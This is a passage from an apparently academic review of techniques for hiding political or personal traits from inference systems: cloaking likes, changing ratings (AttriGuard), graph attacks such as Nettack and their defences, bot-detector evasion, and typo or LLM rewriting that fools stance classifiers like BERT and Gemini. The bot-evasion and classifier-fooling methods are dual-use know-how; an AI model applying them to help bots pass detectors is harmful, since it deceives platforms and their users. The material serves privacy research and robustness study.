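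The exact numbers for naive Bayes are uncertain. In a workshop paper with the same title, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) reported an average of 50.6 likes instead of 56.8, and 15.5 instead of 7.4 for "is lesbian". The figures for logistic regression were the same. The two models are also compared on different users, because they put different people in the top tenth. But the difference between averages of about 50 and 7 likes is too large for these details to explain.

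Double counting may not help the firm against users who add features. If several accounts on the opposite side have the same followers, naive Bayes also gives full weight to each one the evader adds. Chen and colleagues didn't test additions, but in the 2022 experiment naive Bayes was one of the three classifiers that fell below the random baseline when features were added.

### New likes bring the inference back

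Goethals and colleagues tested how long hiding likes protects users who keep liking new pages. They removed a random half of every user's likes and trained their models on the rest. They then hid just enough of each targeted user's remaining likes that the model no longer targeted that person. This took an average of three likes for Democrats, six for Republicans and eight for men. Finally, they gradually restored the removed half to simulate new likes.

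The protection faded quickly. Of the people who had hidden "male", only 57.6 per cent were still off the list when they had 10 per cent more likes, and 21.5 per cent when their likes had doubled. By then, fewer than 20 per cent of the people who had hidden "Republican" were still off the list. These percentages cover only people whom the model would have targeted at both the start and the end without cloaking.

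Goethals and colleagues' solution is to hide whole groups of related pages, which they call metafeatures. They formed the groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each user's likes as a mixture of a fixed number of topics, in this case 50. Each page goes to the topic in which it has the most weight. When a user hides one page, the platform also hides every other page in the same topic, including any that the user likes later.

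John's two likes belong to different topics, one with pages such as Fox News, Sarah Palin and the Tea Party Patriots, and the other mostly about Christianity. Hiding both topics removes 16 of his 88 likes and lowers his score to 0.120. When his likes grow to 175, his score is 0.126, well below the new cutoff of 0.194. If he had hidden only the two original pages, his score would have been 0.225, putting him back on the list.

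Among all the people who hid "male", hiding topics kept 86.6 per cent off the list after their likes had doubled, compared with 21.5 per cent for hiding single pages. Hiding topics also helped with the other traits, though less with sexual orientation, where hiding single pages already lasted longer. With single pages hidden, people who really had the trait returned to the list more often than people the model had targeted by mistake, but hiding topics nearly eliminated this difference.

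Goethals and colleagues also tried two simpler alternatives. In the first, users hid pages by Facebook's page categories, such as "Public Figure". This protected them less well than using the 50 topics and hid more pages on average. In the second, users hid enough likes to fall out of the top 10 per cent, while the observer targeted only the top 5 per cent. The protection lasted longer but still faded, because this method did not hide future likes.

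The likes in the data have no dates, so the experiment uses a random half of each profile as the "future" likes. If people's interests change over time, the protection could last longer or shorter than it did in the experiment. During an election campaign, for instance, someone might like dozens of political pages in a month, many of them about candidates who were unknown when the platform worked out the topics. The platform would have to assign those pages to a topic before it could hide them.

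A Twitter user who unfollows a few accounts has the same problem. Someone who stops following two atheist writers but stays interested in atheism will probably follow others. Additions can also lose their effect as new follows on the user's own side gradually outweigh them. Goethals and colleagues did not test how quickly that happens.

### The loss of wanted personalisation

A platform uses the same likes for other purposes, some of which the user may welcome. A service might estimate a user's openness, for example, to recommend more adventurous music. Goethals and colleagues measured how much cloaking worsens predictions of openness and the other Big Five personality traits: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. They had personality questionnaire scores for 137,529 users and compared them with the scores a model predicted from likes before and after cloaking.

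Predictions got slightly worse. They generally worsened more when users hid whole topics, and most when the hidden trait was gender, followed by politics. Goethals and colleagues call the effect fairly small in most cases, but say they can't judge how much value a user would lose.

Hiding likes could harm recommendations for particular things more than it harms predictions of personality. Likes are only moderately related to personality to begin with, and a broad trait such as extraversion leaves traces in many parts of a profile. John's Christianity topic, however, includes the bands Third Day and Switchfoot, so a platform that hid the topic from all its models might stop telling him about their concerts. He would have 149 likes left for personalisation, compared with 173 if he had hidden only two likes. The hidden likes, 15 per cent of his total, would all come from two of his main interests.

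### Removing profile details and friends

An older Facebook study, *Inferring Private Information Using Social Network Data* (Lindamood, Heatherly and colleagues, 2009), removed traces from everybody at once. The researchers collected more than 167,000 profiles from the Dallas/Fort Worth area, with almost 4.5 million profile details and over 3 million friendships. About 35,000 of these people described themselves as conservative or liberal.

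The researchers ranked the profile details by how strongly they revealed political affiliation, and deleted the top ten from every profile that contained them. From each person's friendships, they deleted the ten that revealed the most. They then trained classifiers on a random half of the users and tested them on the other half, and repeated this to make five runs. The table shows the average percentage of users each classifier labelled correctly.

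| Classifier | Nothing removed | 10 friendships removed | 10 details removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 79.4 | 79.4 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Friendships only | 71.6 | 58.6 | 69.8 | 60.7 |
| Average of the two | 79.7 | 78.0 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 75.3 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 67.9 |

Removing friendships did little to the classifier that averaged friendships and profile details, because it could still infer people's affiliation from the details. Removing the same ten details from everyone's profile lowered its accuracy by eight points, a large drop for a single list. The list may have worked because these profiles were small, averaging about 27 details each, compared with hundreds of follows on Twitter. Lindamood and colleagues don't give the proportion of conservatives and liberals, so we can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy came from guessing the more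 common affiliation.

Deleting the most revealing detail, which indicated a liberal, lowered the details-only classifier's accuracy to about that of always guessing the majority. Deleting the next one, which indicated a conservative, brought accuracy back nearly to where it had started. Accuracy then declined slowly with each further deletion. Lindamood and colleagues explain that the first deletion tipped the balance towards "conservative" and the second restored it. A person trying to evade the classifier would delete only details that indicate their own side, and so would never restore the balance. The ten-detail result therefore doesn't show what ten well-chosen deletions could do for one liberal.

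They also deleted the details before splitting the users into training and test sets, so the classifiers learned from altered profiles. This is more like a company cleaning its data before sharing it than a user trying to mislead an existing classifier. Heatherly, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham (2013) developed three such cleaning techniques in *Preventing Private Information Inference Attacks on Social Networks*, and reported that these weakened both classifiers that use a person's own details and those that use their connections.

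### Changing old entries and adding new ones

The most direct comparison of adding traces with changing existing ones uses app ratings instead of follows. In *AttriGuard*, Jia and Gong (2018) tried to stop a classifier from using people's Google Play ratings to infer which of 25 cities they had lived in. Their data covered 16,238 users and 10,000 apps, of which the average user had rated 23, or 0.23 per cent.

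AttriGuard, their defence, is software that changes ratings on the user's behalf. It trains its own classifier on people who have made their city public, then works out the fewest changes that would make this classifier infer each of the 25 cities. One of the cities needs no changes, because it is the one the classifier already infers. The software then picks a city at random, with probability

Mᵢ = pᵢ / (μnᵢ + λ)

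where pᵢ is the target probability of city i, for example its share of the population, and nᵢ is the number of changes needed to reach it. The software sets μ and λ so that the probabilities add up to 1 and the average number of changes stays within the user's budget. Cities that need many changes become less likely.

The same method could work for a stance. Suppose a quarter of the population supports a topic, and a supporter needs three changes to look like an opponent. With no limit on changes, the software would leave the profile alone a quarter of the time and make the three changes otherwise, for an average of 2.25. If the average were limited to 1.5, it would make the three changes half the time. Unlike the addition and removal heuristics, the software doesn't need the user's real stance, so nobody could steal a list of hidden opinions from it.

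Jia and Gong compared letting the software only change or delete existing ratings, only add ratings for apps the user hadn't rated, or do both. For the same average number of changes, doing both hid the user's city best, and changing or deleting existing ratings hid it worst. Their explanation is that a user with 23 ratings has only 23 entries to change but nearly 10,000 to add. When changing existing ratings couldn't make the classifier predict a given city, the software was allowed to add ratings too, so changing existing ratings alone would probably have done even worse.

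The goal of looking like someone from a particular other city also favoured adding traces, because deleting traces of the user's own city rarely provides evidence of the other one. With only two stances, weaker evidence for one counts in favour of the other, so removing traces should be at less of a disadvantage.

A neural network inferred the right city for 39 per cent of users. With both kinds of change allowed, AttriGuard reduced this to about 10 per cent by changing at most four ratings per user on average. That is no better than naming the most common city every time. The changes worked against the neural network even though AttriGuard had chosen them using logistic regression. The small convolutional network in the 2022 experiment resisted changes chosen with a linear model, but AttriGuard's result suggests that this resistance isn't typical of neural networks.

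Jia and Gong also trained the defender's and the observer's classifiers on entirely different users, which the 2022 study did not do. The observer's accuracy stayed below 15 per cent. This is encouraging for evaders, but both groups came from the same collection of Google Play users, and each had thousands of people. Weights learned from a few hundred labelled Twitter users would probably transfer less well.

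Some observers adapted to AttriGuard by training a neural network on altered profiles, but this made almost no difference to the network's accuracy. Another method simplified the ratings into broad patterns to filter out unusual entries. Its accuracy fell more slowly as the number of changes grew, but it identified only 27 per cent of users correctly even when nobody used AttriGuard. Jia and Gong acknowledge that a better way of detecting the changes might defeat their defence.

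Jia and Gong also tested how the changes affect recommendations. They set aside five apps that each user had rated and counted how many a recommender system would suggest. When they adjusted each defence to reduce the observer's accuracy to about 10 per cent, AttriGuard harmed the recommendations less than the four alternatives. One of those, BlurMe, works much like the addition heuristic, adding ratings for the apps that point most strongly away from the user's real attribute. Jia and Gong attribute AttriGuard's advantage to searching for the fewest changes instead of following a fixed ranking. Much of the advantage probably comes from stopping as soon as a user's ratings have changed enough, since BlurMe adds the same number of ratings for everyone.

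### Why removal worked on Facebook but not on Twitter

| Study | Typical profile | Choice of removals | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | about 190 to 310 likes | largest weights among the user's own likes | user leaves the top 10% of scores |
| Goethals and colleagues | about 90 to 130 likes | the same, or whole topics | user leaves the top 5% and stays out |
| Lindamood and colleagues | about 27 profile details | one list of details for everyone | lower accuracy over all users |
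| Jia and Gong | 23 app ratings | separate choice for each user | lower accuracy over all users |
| Waniek and colleagues | hundreds of follows | overall ranking for the topic | lower F1 over all users |

Chen and colleagues removed only likes that a user had, so every removal lowered the score. A single list for everyone would include likes that some users don't have. Even the man with the highest predicted probability of being gay had only six of the model's ten strongest indicators among his own ten strongest likes. A standard list of ten would have wasted up to four removals on him, and surely more on most other people. This supports AlDayel's suspicion that absent features made removal less effective on Twitter.

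The Facebook data also contained stronger evidence to remove, and that evidence was probably less thinly spread than on Twitter. The 7,301 users in the test on political party had liked 127,103 pages, with an average of about 15 users per page, compared with about two followers per account in the Twitter data on atheism.

How the researchers measured success probably mattered at least as much. The two studies of likes counted how many removals it took to get each person off the target list, then averaged the counts. Waniek and colleagues made the same number of changes to every profile and recalculated the F1 score for the whole group. A removal that moved an atheist halfway to the classifier's decision boundary would not have changed F1, but it could well have taken the same person off an advertiser's list. Removal could therefore look effective or useless depending on the measure, even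 with the same data and weights.

Hiding a few well-chosen likes may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid targeted advertising, at least until they like new pages. The results are much less encouraging for someone who wants an observer to infer the opposite stance, or no stance. None of the five studies shows that a few removals chosen for the individual can achieve either on a topic where the person's whole profile fits their opinion.

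Who removes the traces also matters. Goethals and colleagues point out that cloaking needs the platform's cooperation, and the platform may not want to weaken its own targeting. If it agrees, users can keep reading the pages they have hidden, and the platform can hide new ones automatically. A Twitter user who acts alone has to unfollow an account, losing its posts from their feed, and do this again as their follow list grows. But unfollowing changes what outsiders can see, while a cloaking button leaves public likes visible to them.

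## Classifiers that learn from the whole graph

The classifiers in the earlier experiments treat a follow as one entry in the user's row, which contains nothing else about the followed account. A graph classifier labels a user from the user's own features and links and those of connected users. Following a preacher adds an entry to the user's row and also lets the classifier use the words in the preacher's posts as evidence. The follow can therefore affect the label even if nobody in the training data follows the same preacher.

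Most experiments on misleading these classifiers use networks of scientific papers. A network of American political blogs comes closer to stance detection, and a few recent tests use Twitter accounts to study bots.

### How a graph classifier labels a user

A graph consists of nodes, here users, and edges, the connections between them. Two users with an edge between them are neighbours. The standard graph neural network is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which labels users in five steps:

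1. Start with a row of features for each user, such as the words in their posts.
2. Multiply the features by learned weights, which reduces each row to a few numbers.
3. Replace each user's numbers with a weighted combination of their own and their neighbours' numbers.
4. Set any negative numbers to zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new weights, and convert the result into a probability for each label.

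The formula for one round is

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

H⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of numbers after l rounds, with one row per user, and H⁽⁰⁾ is the table of features. W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. Ã has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and for each user paired with themselves. D̃ holds each user's d, their number of neighbours plus one. Together, the two D̃ terms weight neighbour j's numbers by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) in user i's total, so the result is roughly an average.

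In an invented example, the words in three users' posts give each of them a single number, positive for liberal and negative for conservative. Ann has 0.2, Ben 0.6 and Cal −1.0. Ann and Ben are neighbours, and Cal has no connections. Ann then follows Cal, which raises her d from 2 to 3 and Cal's from 1 to 2. After one round, her number is

0.2/3 + 0.6/√6 − 1.0/√6 = −0.10

The table leaves out step 4 and the second set of weights to keep the arithmetic simple.

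| User | Own number | Before, round 1 | Before, round 2 | After, round 1 | After, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Cal | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.42 | −0.25 |

Ann now looks slightly conservative because of Cal's posts, although her own posts haven't changed. The second round adds information from neighbours of neighbours, so Ben's score falls from 0.40 to 0.15 even though he did nothing. Someone who hides their stance from a graph classifier also changes their friends' scores.

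A GCN usually trains on the whole network, including users whose stance the observer doesn't know. Only the known stances count towards the training error, but everyone's edges affect the result. If Ann follows Cal and the observer retrains the classifier, her new edge becomes part of the training data. Researchers therefore often retrain the classifier before they measure the effect of a change, so they test poisoning as well as evasion.

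### Nettack and the political blogs

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, a program that searches for changes that make a graph classifier mislabel one chosen node, the target. It can add or remove edges or alter features. Researchers still use it for comparison, for instance in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

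Two of the three test networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, consist of scientific papers connected by citations, each labelled with its field of research. The third has 1,222 political blogs from around the 2004 presidential election, labelled liberal or conservative, with 16,714 edges between them.

Nettack chooses its changes with a simplified GCN that leaves out step 4, so two rounds reduce to the formula Â²XW. Â is the table of edges after the division by √(dᵢdⱼ), X is the table of features and W is one set of weights. The program calculates how much each possible change would raise the score of a wrong label relative to the right one. It makes the best change, recalculates, and continues until the budget runs out. It also rejects changes that would noticeably alter how many neighbours a node typically has in the network. This hides the changes from someone who checks network-wide statistics,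 but a reader of the target blog could still spot a long list of new links.

The budget is the target's number of neighbours plus two. For an average paper in Cora-ML, that is about eight changes. The average blog has 27 neighbours, so its budget is 29 changes. Zügner and colleagues describe the changes as few, which is a better description for the papers than for the blogs.

They tried two kinds of attack. A direct attack changes the target's own edges. An influencer attack changes only what belongs to other nodes, in this case five of the target's neighbours. In each of five runs, they attacked 40 targets that the simplified model had initially labelled correctly. They then retrained three classifiers on the altered network, namely the GCN, a column network (another type of graph neural network) and DeepWalk. DeepWalk takes random walks through the network, gives similar numbers to nodes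 that appear on the same walks, and uses logistic regression to label them. The table shows the percentage of target blogs that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Change to the network | GCN | Column network | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 92 | 63 |
| Nettack, target's own edges | 6 | 47 | 6 |
| Simple gradient method, target's own edges | 41 | 55 | 37 |
| Random new edges to the other side | 36 | 56 | 30 |
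| Nettack, through five neighbours | 86 | 62 | 91 |

The changes transferred almost perfectly from the simplified model to the closely related GCN. The column network still labelled nearly half of the blogs correctly, compared with about a fifth of the papers in the two citation networks. The DeepWalk results are hard to trust, because an attack through neighbours should not raise the share of correct labels from 63 to 91 per cent.

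Adding random edges to blogs on the other side lowered the GCN's score to 36 per cent, slightly below the result of the gradient method, which uses the slope of the model's error to choose edges. An evader could do this without training a model, as long as they knew which blogs were on the other side.

The large budget probably explains much of this. A liberal blog with 27 liberal neighbours that adds 29 conservative ones has more conservative neighbours than liberal ones, and a person who looked only at its links might relabel it too. The blog results therefore show that extensive changes to a blog's links mislead a graph classifier, but not that a handful of new links would.

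Changes made by an evader's friends help much less. When Nettack changed only five neighbours, the GCN still labelled 86 per cent of the blogs correctly. The same attack lowered its accuracy to 67 per cent on Cora-ML and 62 per cent on Citeseer, where nodes have fewer neighbours and each one has more influence.

Zügner and colleagues also tested how much of the network an attacker needs to see. On Cora-ML, direct attacks remained effective when Nettack had only the 10% of the network closest to the target, while influencer attacks needed about three quarters of the network. This is encouraging for ordinary users, who can look up their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours but can't see the whole network.

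### Why attacks add more edges than they delete

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared the changes made by several attack methods. All the methods added more edges than they removed, and they tended to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels. For example, when Nettack attacked a Cora-ML paper with three neighbours, it removed the edge to a paper that shared some of its words and added edges to two papers that shared none.

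Wu and colleagues explain that changing an edge has more effect than changing a feature because a new edge brings in all of a neighbour's features at once. The neighbours' features can easily outweigh a change to a single feature of the target.

The averaging step helps explain why adding edges has more effect than deleting them. Suppose an invented liberal blog has no features of its own and 24 liberal neighbours, each with a value of +1 and a d of 25. One round of averaging gives the blog a score of 24/25 = 0.96. If it deletes 12 edges, its score falls to 12/√(13 × 25) = 0.67, and the score stays positive as long as one neighbour remains. If it instead adds 12 edges to similar conservative blogs with values of −1, its score falls to 0.40. The 25th addition makes the score negative.

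A new neighbour with few connections counts for more than one with many, because the weight is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). If the conservative blogs had only one other neighbour each, nine additions would be enough. Against a GCN, following a little-known account with strongly partisan posts could therefore be more useful than following a celebrity, whereas the most useful accounts to follow against the linear classifiers described earlier were mostly well known.

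Adding also beat removing in the 2022 Twitter experiment, but for partly different reasons, since its linear classifiers don't average over neighbours.

The general weakness of these classifiers extends to the blogs. An attack by Wu and colleagues left a GCN correctly labelling only 1 per cent of 100 randomly chosen blogs. However, they used Cora-ML to check the tendency to connect dissimilar nodes, so it is less certain how far that tendency holds for the blogs.

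### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

If attacks connect dissimilar nodes, an observer can look for such edges and delete them before training. Wu and colleagues measured the Jaccard similarity between the words of each pair of connected papers and deleted every edge with a similarity of zero, meaning the two papers had no words in common.

After a Nettack attack on 40 papers in Cora-ML, the undefended GCN labelled 2.5 per cent of them correctly, while the defended GCN labelled 60 per cent correctly. On Citeseer, the defence raised the figure from 2.5 to 77.5 per cent. On the unaltered Cora-ML network, the defence lowered accuracy only slightly, from 80.9 to 80.7 per cent.

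This defence cannot work on the blog data, which contain no text or other features. Wu and colleagues gave each blog one feature that no other blog has, to give the GCN an input. Any two blogs therefore have a similarity of zero, so the defence would delete every edge. Wu and colleagues tested the defence only on the two citation networks. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) also notes that the method needs node features.

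An observer could compare the blogs' neighbours instead of their words. A single link to the other side would stand out because the two blogs would have few neighbours in common. But if an evader links to ten blogs that all link to each other, it shares nine neighbours with each of them, so the new links look more normal.

Social media users have features, but the rule would need adjusting. Two people who have each written thousands of posts will nearly always share some words, so deleting only edges with zero similarity would remove almost none. With a higher threshold, the observer would also delete honest follows, such as those of a reporter who covers both parties.

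Edges based on mentions would cause more trouble, because people also mention accounts they oppose. *GARNET* (2022) reports that defences which assume neighbours are alike perform rather poorly on networks where neighbours often differ.

### Rebuilding the graph

Other defences clean the table of edges as a whole, and some of them need no features. One uses a low-rank approximation, which describes the table with a few broad patterns. If liberal blogs mostly link to liberal blogs and conservative blogs to conservative ones, two patterns capture much of the table. According to *GARNET*, Entezari and colleagues observed that Nettack mainly changes detail outside the strongest patterns. Their defence keeps only the strongest patterns.

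Keeping only a graph's main patterns doesn't necessarily remove an evader's connection to the other side. For example, two camps might each have 100 blogs, with every blog linked to everyone in its own camp and nobody in the other. If one blog adds an edge to a blog in the other camp, keeping only the two main patterns shrinks that edge to about 2 per cent of its strength. But it also creates edges of about 1 per cent of that original strength to each of the other 99 blogs in the opposing camp, so the evader's total connection to that camp hardly changes.

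In *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) went further by learning a cleaned table of edges and a classifier together. Their method, Pro-GNN, minimises

‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖_* + γL

where A is the observed table and S is the cleaned one. The first term keeps S close to A, the second favours fewer and weaker edges, and the third favours a few broad patterns. L is the classifier's training error, and α, β and γ set the importance of each term. The full version has another term that favours edges between nodes with similar features, which Jin and colleagues left out for the blogs.

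They tested the defences on the blogs with metattack, which changes edges anywhere in the network to lower overall accuracy. The table shows the percentage of blogs labelled correctly after retraining.

| Share of edges changed | GCN | GCN with low-rank table | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7 | 95.3 | 93.2 |
| 5% | 73.1 | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| 10% | 70.7 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| 15% | 65.0 | 68.1 | 86.0 |
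| 20% | 51.3 | 57.3 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 49.2 | 48.7 | 63.2 |

Pro-GNN loses between two and three points on the unaltered network, but its score falls far less than the others' as the changes accumulate. The low-rank defence helps against smaller changes, but at 25 per cent both it and the plain GCN do no better than a classifier with no edges, which scored 51.8. Jin and colleagues point out that the low-rank defence was meant for attacks on single targets, so this test puts it at a disadvantage.

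Even the 5 per cent attack changes more than 800 edges, which can be anywhere in the network. One blogger couldn't do this, though a large coordinated group might. For a single evader, the figures mostly show how well the observer could clean up a network that other people had already disturbed.

Low-rank tables can also take much more space to store. *GARNET* explains that the approximation fills in a number for nearly every pair of nodes, including those with no edge between them. For a million users, that means up to a trillion numbers, while the original table stores only the follows that exist.

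### When the attacker adapts to the defence

The early tests favoured the defences because the attacks were not designed with them in mind. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) reviewed 49 published defences and designed new attacks against seven popular ones, including the Jaccard filter, the low-rank table and Pro-GNN. Their attacker knows the model, its weights, the data and the defence.

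Mujkanovic and colleagues needed only about half an hour to get a first version of an attack on the Jaccard filter working. The attack considers only edges that the filter would keep. Adapting to the low-rank defence took three days. They estimated how much of each possible new edge would survive the approximation and favoured edges that would survive, which often meant connecting to nodes with many neighbours rather than few. Changing 2 per cent of the edges in Cora-ML then lowered accuracy below 24 per cent.

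The new attacks lowered the measured robustness of the seven defences by 40 per cent on average. Robustness here is the area under a curve of accuracy against the number of changes, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 points. Almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN that the researchers had tuned with equal care.

Deleting edges was disproportionately effective against three of the defences. Two of them give less influence to neighbours that don't resemble the rest, which probably explains the result for those two. If the classifier largely ignores an evader's unusual new neighbours, the old ones remain the main evidence, and the evader has more to gain by removing them. So whether the usual advice to add edges works depends on the observer's defence, which an evader will seldom know.

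These results come from citation networks, mainly Cora-ML and Citeseer, and the defences performed differently even on those two, so the 40 per cent figure may not apply to political blogs or Twitter. Mujkanovic and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and the data, which is unrealistic for a person hiding a stance. They make this assumption to find a defence's weaknesses, and acknowledge that a real attacker is unlikely to know so much. Even a failed attack wouldn't prove that a defence is safe. That requires a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no permitted change can flip a label.

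### Tests on bot networks

Recent work on social media has tested graph classifiers that detect bots. A bot's operator wants it to pass as human, much as an evader wants to pass as someone on the other side. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) used large language models to guide changes to bots' text and connections, and lowered the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6 per cent. That figure combines both kinds of change, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing connections alone.

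*My Brother Helps Me* (2023) tests a different approach, in which a bot's operator creates a new account and connects it to the bot. The targets were four graph classifiers that also use posts, profile descriptions and account statistics. One of the two datasets, TwiBot-22, has a million Twitter accounts. An attack succeeds if the detector labels the original bot as human, and the study separately checks whether the detector flags the new account. A person hiding a stance could also open a second account, fill it with posts expressing the opposite stance and follow it. This would let them control the features that the classifier receives through the new connection, which they couldn't do by following a stranger.

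*RoBCtrl* (2025) argues that standard graph attacks suit bot detection poorly because the attacker can see neither the full graph nor the model. It uses reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, instead of calculating each edge's effect from the model's weights. An evader would struggle to copy this approach without feedback from the observer.

Stance classifiers may also depend less on edges than the blog classifiers do. The blog data provides only edges as evidence, whereas the 2025 system combined Twitter follows with posts and gained little from its graph network.

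### The edges a user can change

Nettack treats every edge as mutual, but a follow has a direction. Users can follow any public account without asking, but they can't make anyone follow them back. If the observer draws an edge whenever either person follows the other, a single follow creates a mutual edge. Deleting an edge can be harder, because if two people follow each other, the edge remains until both unfollow.

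Facebook is the opposite, because a friendship needs both people's consent and either can end it. An evader there could delete any edge but would have to persuade people on the other side to accept a friend request. Bloggers can change their own links but cannot control who links to them, so a liberal blog that other liberal blogs often cite will keep those edges whatever its owner does.

Users also have no control over what their neighbours post. An evader may follow an account for its conservative posts, and the account may then switch to football. A linear classifier keeps the same weight for that follow until the observer retrains the model, whereas in a graph classifier the new posts change the evader's score as soon as the observer updates the data.

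A platform could offer limited help. *NetFense* (2021) studies how to change edges so that graph classifiers infer less about private attributes, such as age or gender, while other predictions stay useful. It notes that a company can't add or remove friendships for its users, but could offer to hide the most revealing connections from their profiles. Hiding connections only removes edges from an outsider's view, so the average would hardly move for someone whose remaining connections nearly all lean the same way.

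## Checking what still reveals the stance, and what the changes cost

An atheist who follows 25 preachers to mislead a classifier may still have years of posts about evolution, and the platform may have a record of the atheist writers they unfollowed. The changes can therefore mislead the classifier they were designed for and still leave the stance easy to find elsewhere. They also have drawbacks. Following the preachers affects what the user reads, and other people, including friends, can see the follows and may judge the user by them.

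### Typos and paraphrases

Posts are the first thing to check, since most current stance classifiers use text. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Dogan, Altun and colleagues (2022) tested changes that people without technical knowledge could make to their own tweets. They trained two language models, BERT and Twitter-RoBERTa, on the SemEval tweets to label them "favour", "against" or "none". Twitter-RoBERTa is related to BERT but had already been trained on 58 million tweets, so its training data included plenty of typos.

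One researcher altered each of 82 tweets in three ways. Two others then applied the same methods to the same tweets but chose for themselves which words to change, bringing the total to 738 altered tweets. The table shows the percentage of initially correct labels that became wrong after a change.

| Change | Altered tweets | BERT | Twitter-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace letters with lookalikes | 126 | 40% | 32% |
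| Shuffle the letters inside a word | 90 | 40% | 22% |
| Insert spaces inside a word | 84 | 32% | 25% |
| Remove hashtags | 57 | 23% | 11% |
| Use synonyms | 81 | 9% | 12% |
| Use idioms | 27 | 4% | 0% |

Typos work because BERT splits words outside its vocabulary into fragments. For example, "aganist" becomes "ag", "ani" and "st", none of which has much to do with "against". Synonyms and idioms had little effect, and Dogan and colleagues conclude that the models had understood what the tweets meant.

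Typos sometimes made a tweet look neutral, and many evaders would prefer that to looking like an opponent. BERT labeled six of the 82 original tweets and 114 of the 738 altered ones as neutral. Twitter-RoBERTa labeled none of the originals and 99 of the altered tweets as neutral.

The researchers also automated the most promising methods, altering up to four words per tweet and starting with those closest in meaning to the topic. With four words altered, the three best methods lowered BERT's F1 score by 23 to 28 per cent on average and Twitter-RoBERTa's by 20 to 25 per cent. The researchers checked the readability of only five tweets for each setting, and shuffling made two of the five unreadable. Even readable typos look careless, which matters to someone who uses the account for work.

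*Stance Detection Benchmark* (Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) reports a similar weakness. Swapped and mistyped letters lowered a BERT classifier's F1 on the SemEval tweets from 68.4 to 50.3, while adding the irrelevant words "and false is not true" to each sentence lowered it only to 68.0. These are old models, and a current language model can probably read "hlliary clitonn" about as well as a person can.

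### Rewriting with feedback

Rewording works much better when the writer can see how the classifier responds. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media* (He, Tang and Chen, 2026) describes ContentFuzz, a program that uses a language model to generate five rewrites of a post and runs each through a stance classifier. The program stops if the label changes. Otherwise, it keeps the rewrites that made the classifier less confident and generates new versions of the one with the lowest confidence. In tests against RoBERTa on SemEval tweets, half of the successful rewrites needed no more than two rounds.

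The table shows the percentage of correctly labelled posts for which the program found a rewrite with a different label. VAST contains English texts from a New York Times debate section, and C-STANCE contains posts from the Chinese platform Weibo.

| Classifier | SemEval | VAST | C-STANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.3 | 88.3 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa | 67.0 | 70.8 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, simple prompt | 77.3 | 65.5 | 73.7 |
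| COLA, several language-model roles | 48.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 |

Gemini with a simple prompt was the easiest of the four to mislead on the SemEval tweets, although He and colleagues describe it as the most robust. COLA did best on both English datasets, though they tested it on samples of only 100 posts.

Some of the rewrites may have succeeded by becoming vaguer. He et al. used another model to check whether each original logically implied its rewrite and the reverse. Over all three datasets, the implication held more than 90 per cent of the time in both directions. For the SemEval tweets alone, the original implied the rewrite in 81 per cent of cases, and the rewrite implied the original in only 67 per cent. Contradictions were rare, at 2 to 4 per cent. A rewrite that no longer implies the original may have lost the words that revealed the stance, and some users would be happy with that, even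 though the tweet no longer says quite the same thing.

In *StanceAttack*, Zhao and Caragea (2026) used ChatGPT to rewrite texts from two stance datasets to mislead stance classifiers. They report that this method succeeded more often and with fewer attempts than older methods, and that human judges found the new texts natural and faithful to the originals.

An evader without access to the observer's classifier would need rewrites that fool their own classifier to fool the observer's too. He and colleagues found that rewrites transferred fairly well between BERT and RoBERTa but less well to language models that classify from a simple prompt. Their measure overstates this transfer because it counts every post the second classifier gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the rewrite.

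### Political views in ordinary posts

Rewriting the posts about a topic isn't enough if a user's other posts also reveal the stance. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, to infer from people's writing whether they leaned Republican or Democratic, without training the models on the task. They studied 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party, and 1,992 Reddit users whom the researchers labelled by their well-received comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum. For each Reddit user, the researchers collected up to 100 recent comments from outside those two forums.

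A single text revealed fairly little. On Reddit, where a "text" was everything a person had written in one forum, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 60.6 on non-political texts, compared with 50 for random guessing. The model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and those ratings were informative. When Lee and colleagues kept only the most confident predictions for each person and combined them by vote, the F1 rose to 79.9. On Debate.org, the same method reached 68.5 from non-political arguments and 75.0 from political ones. Scores remained strong after the researchers used classifiers to remove more of the texts with political content.

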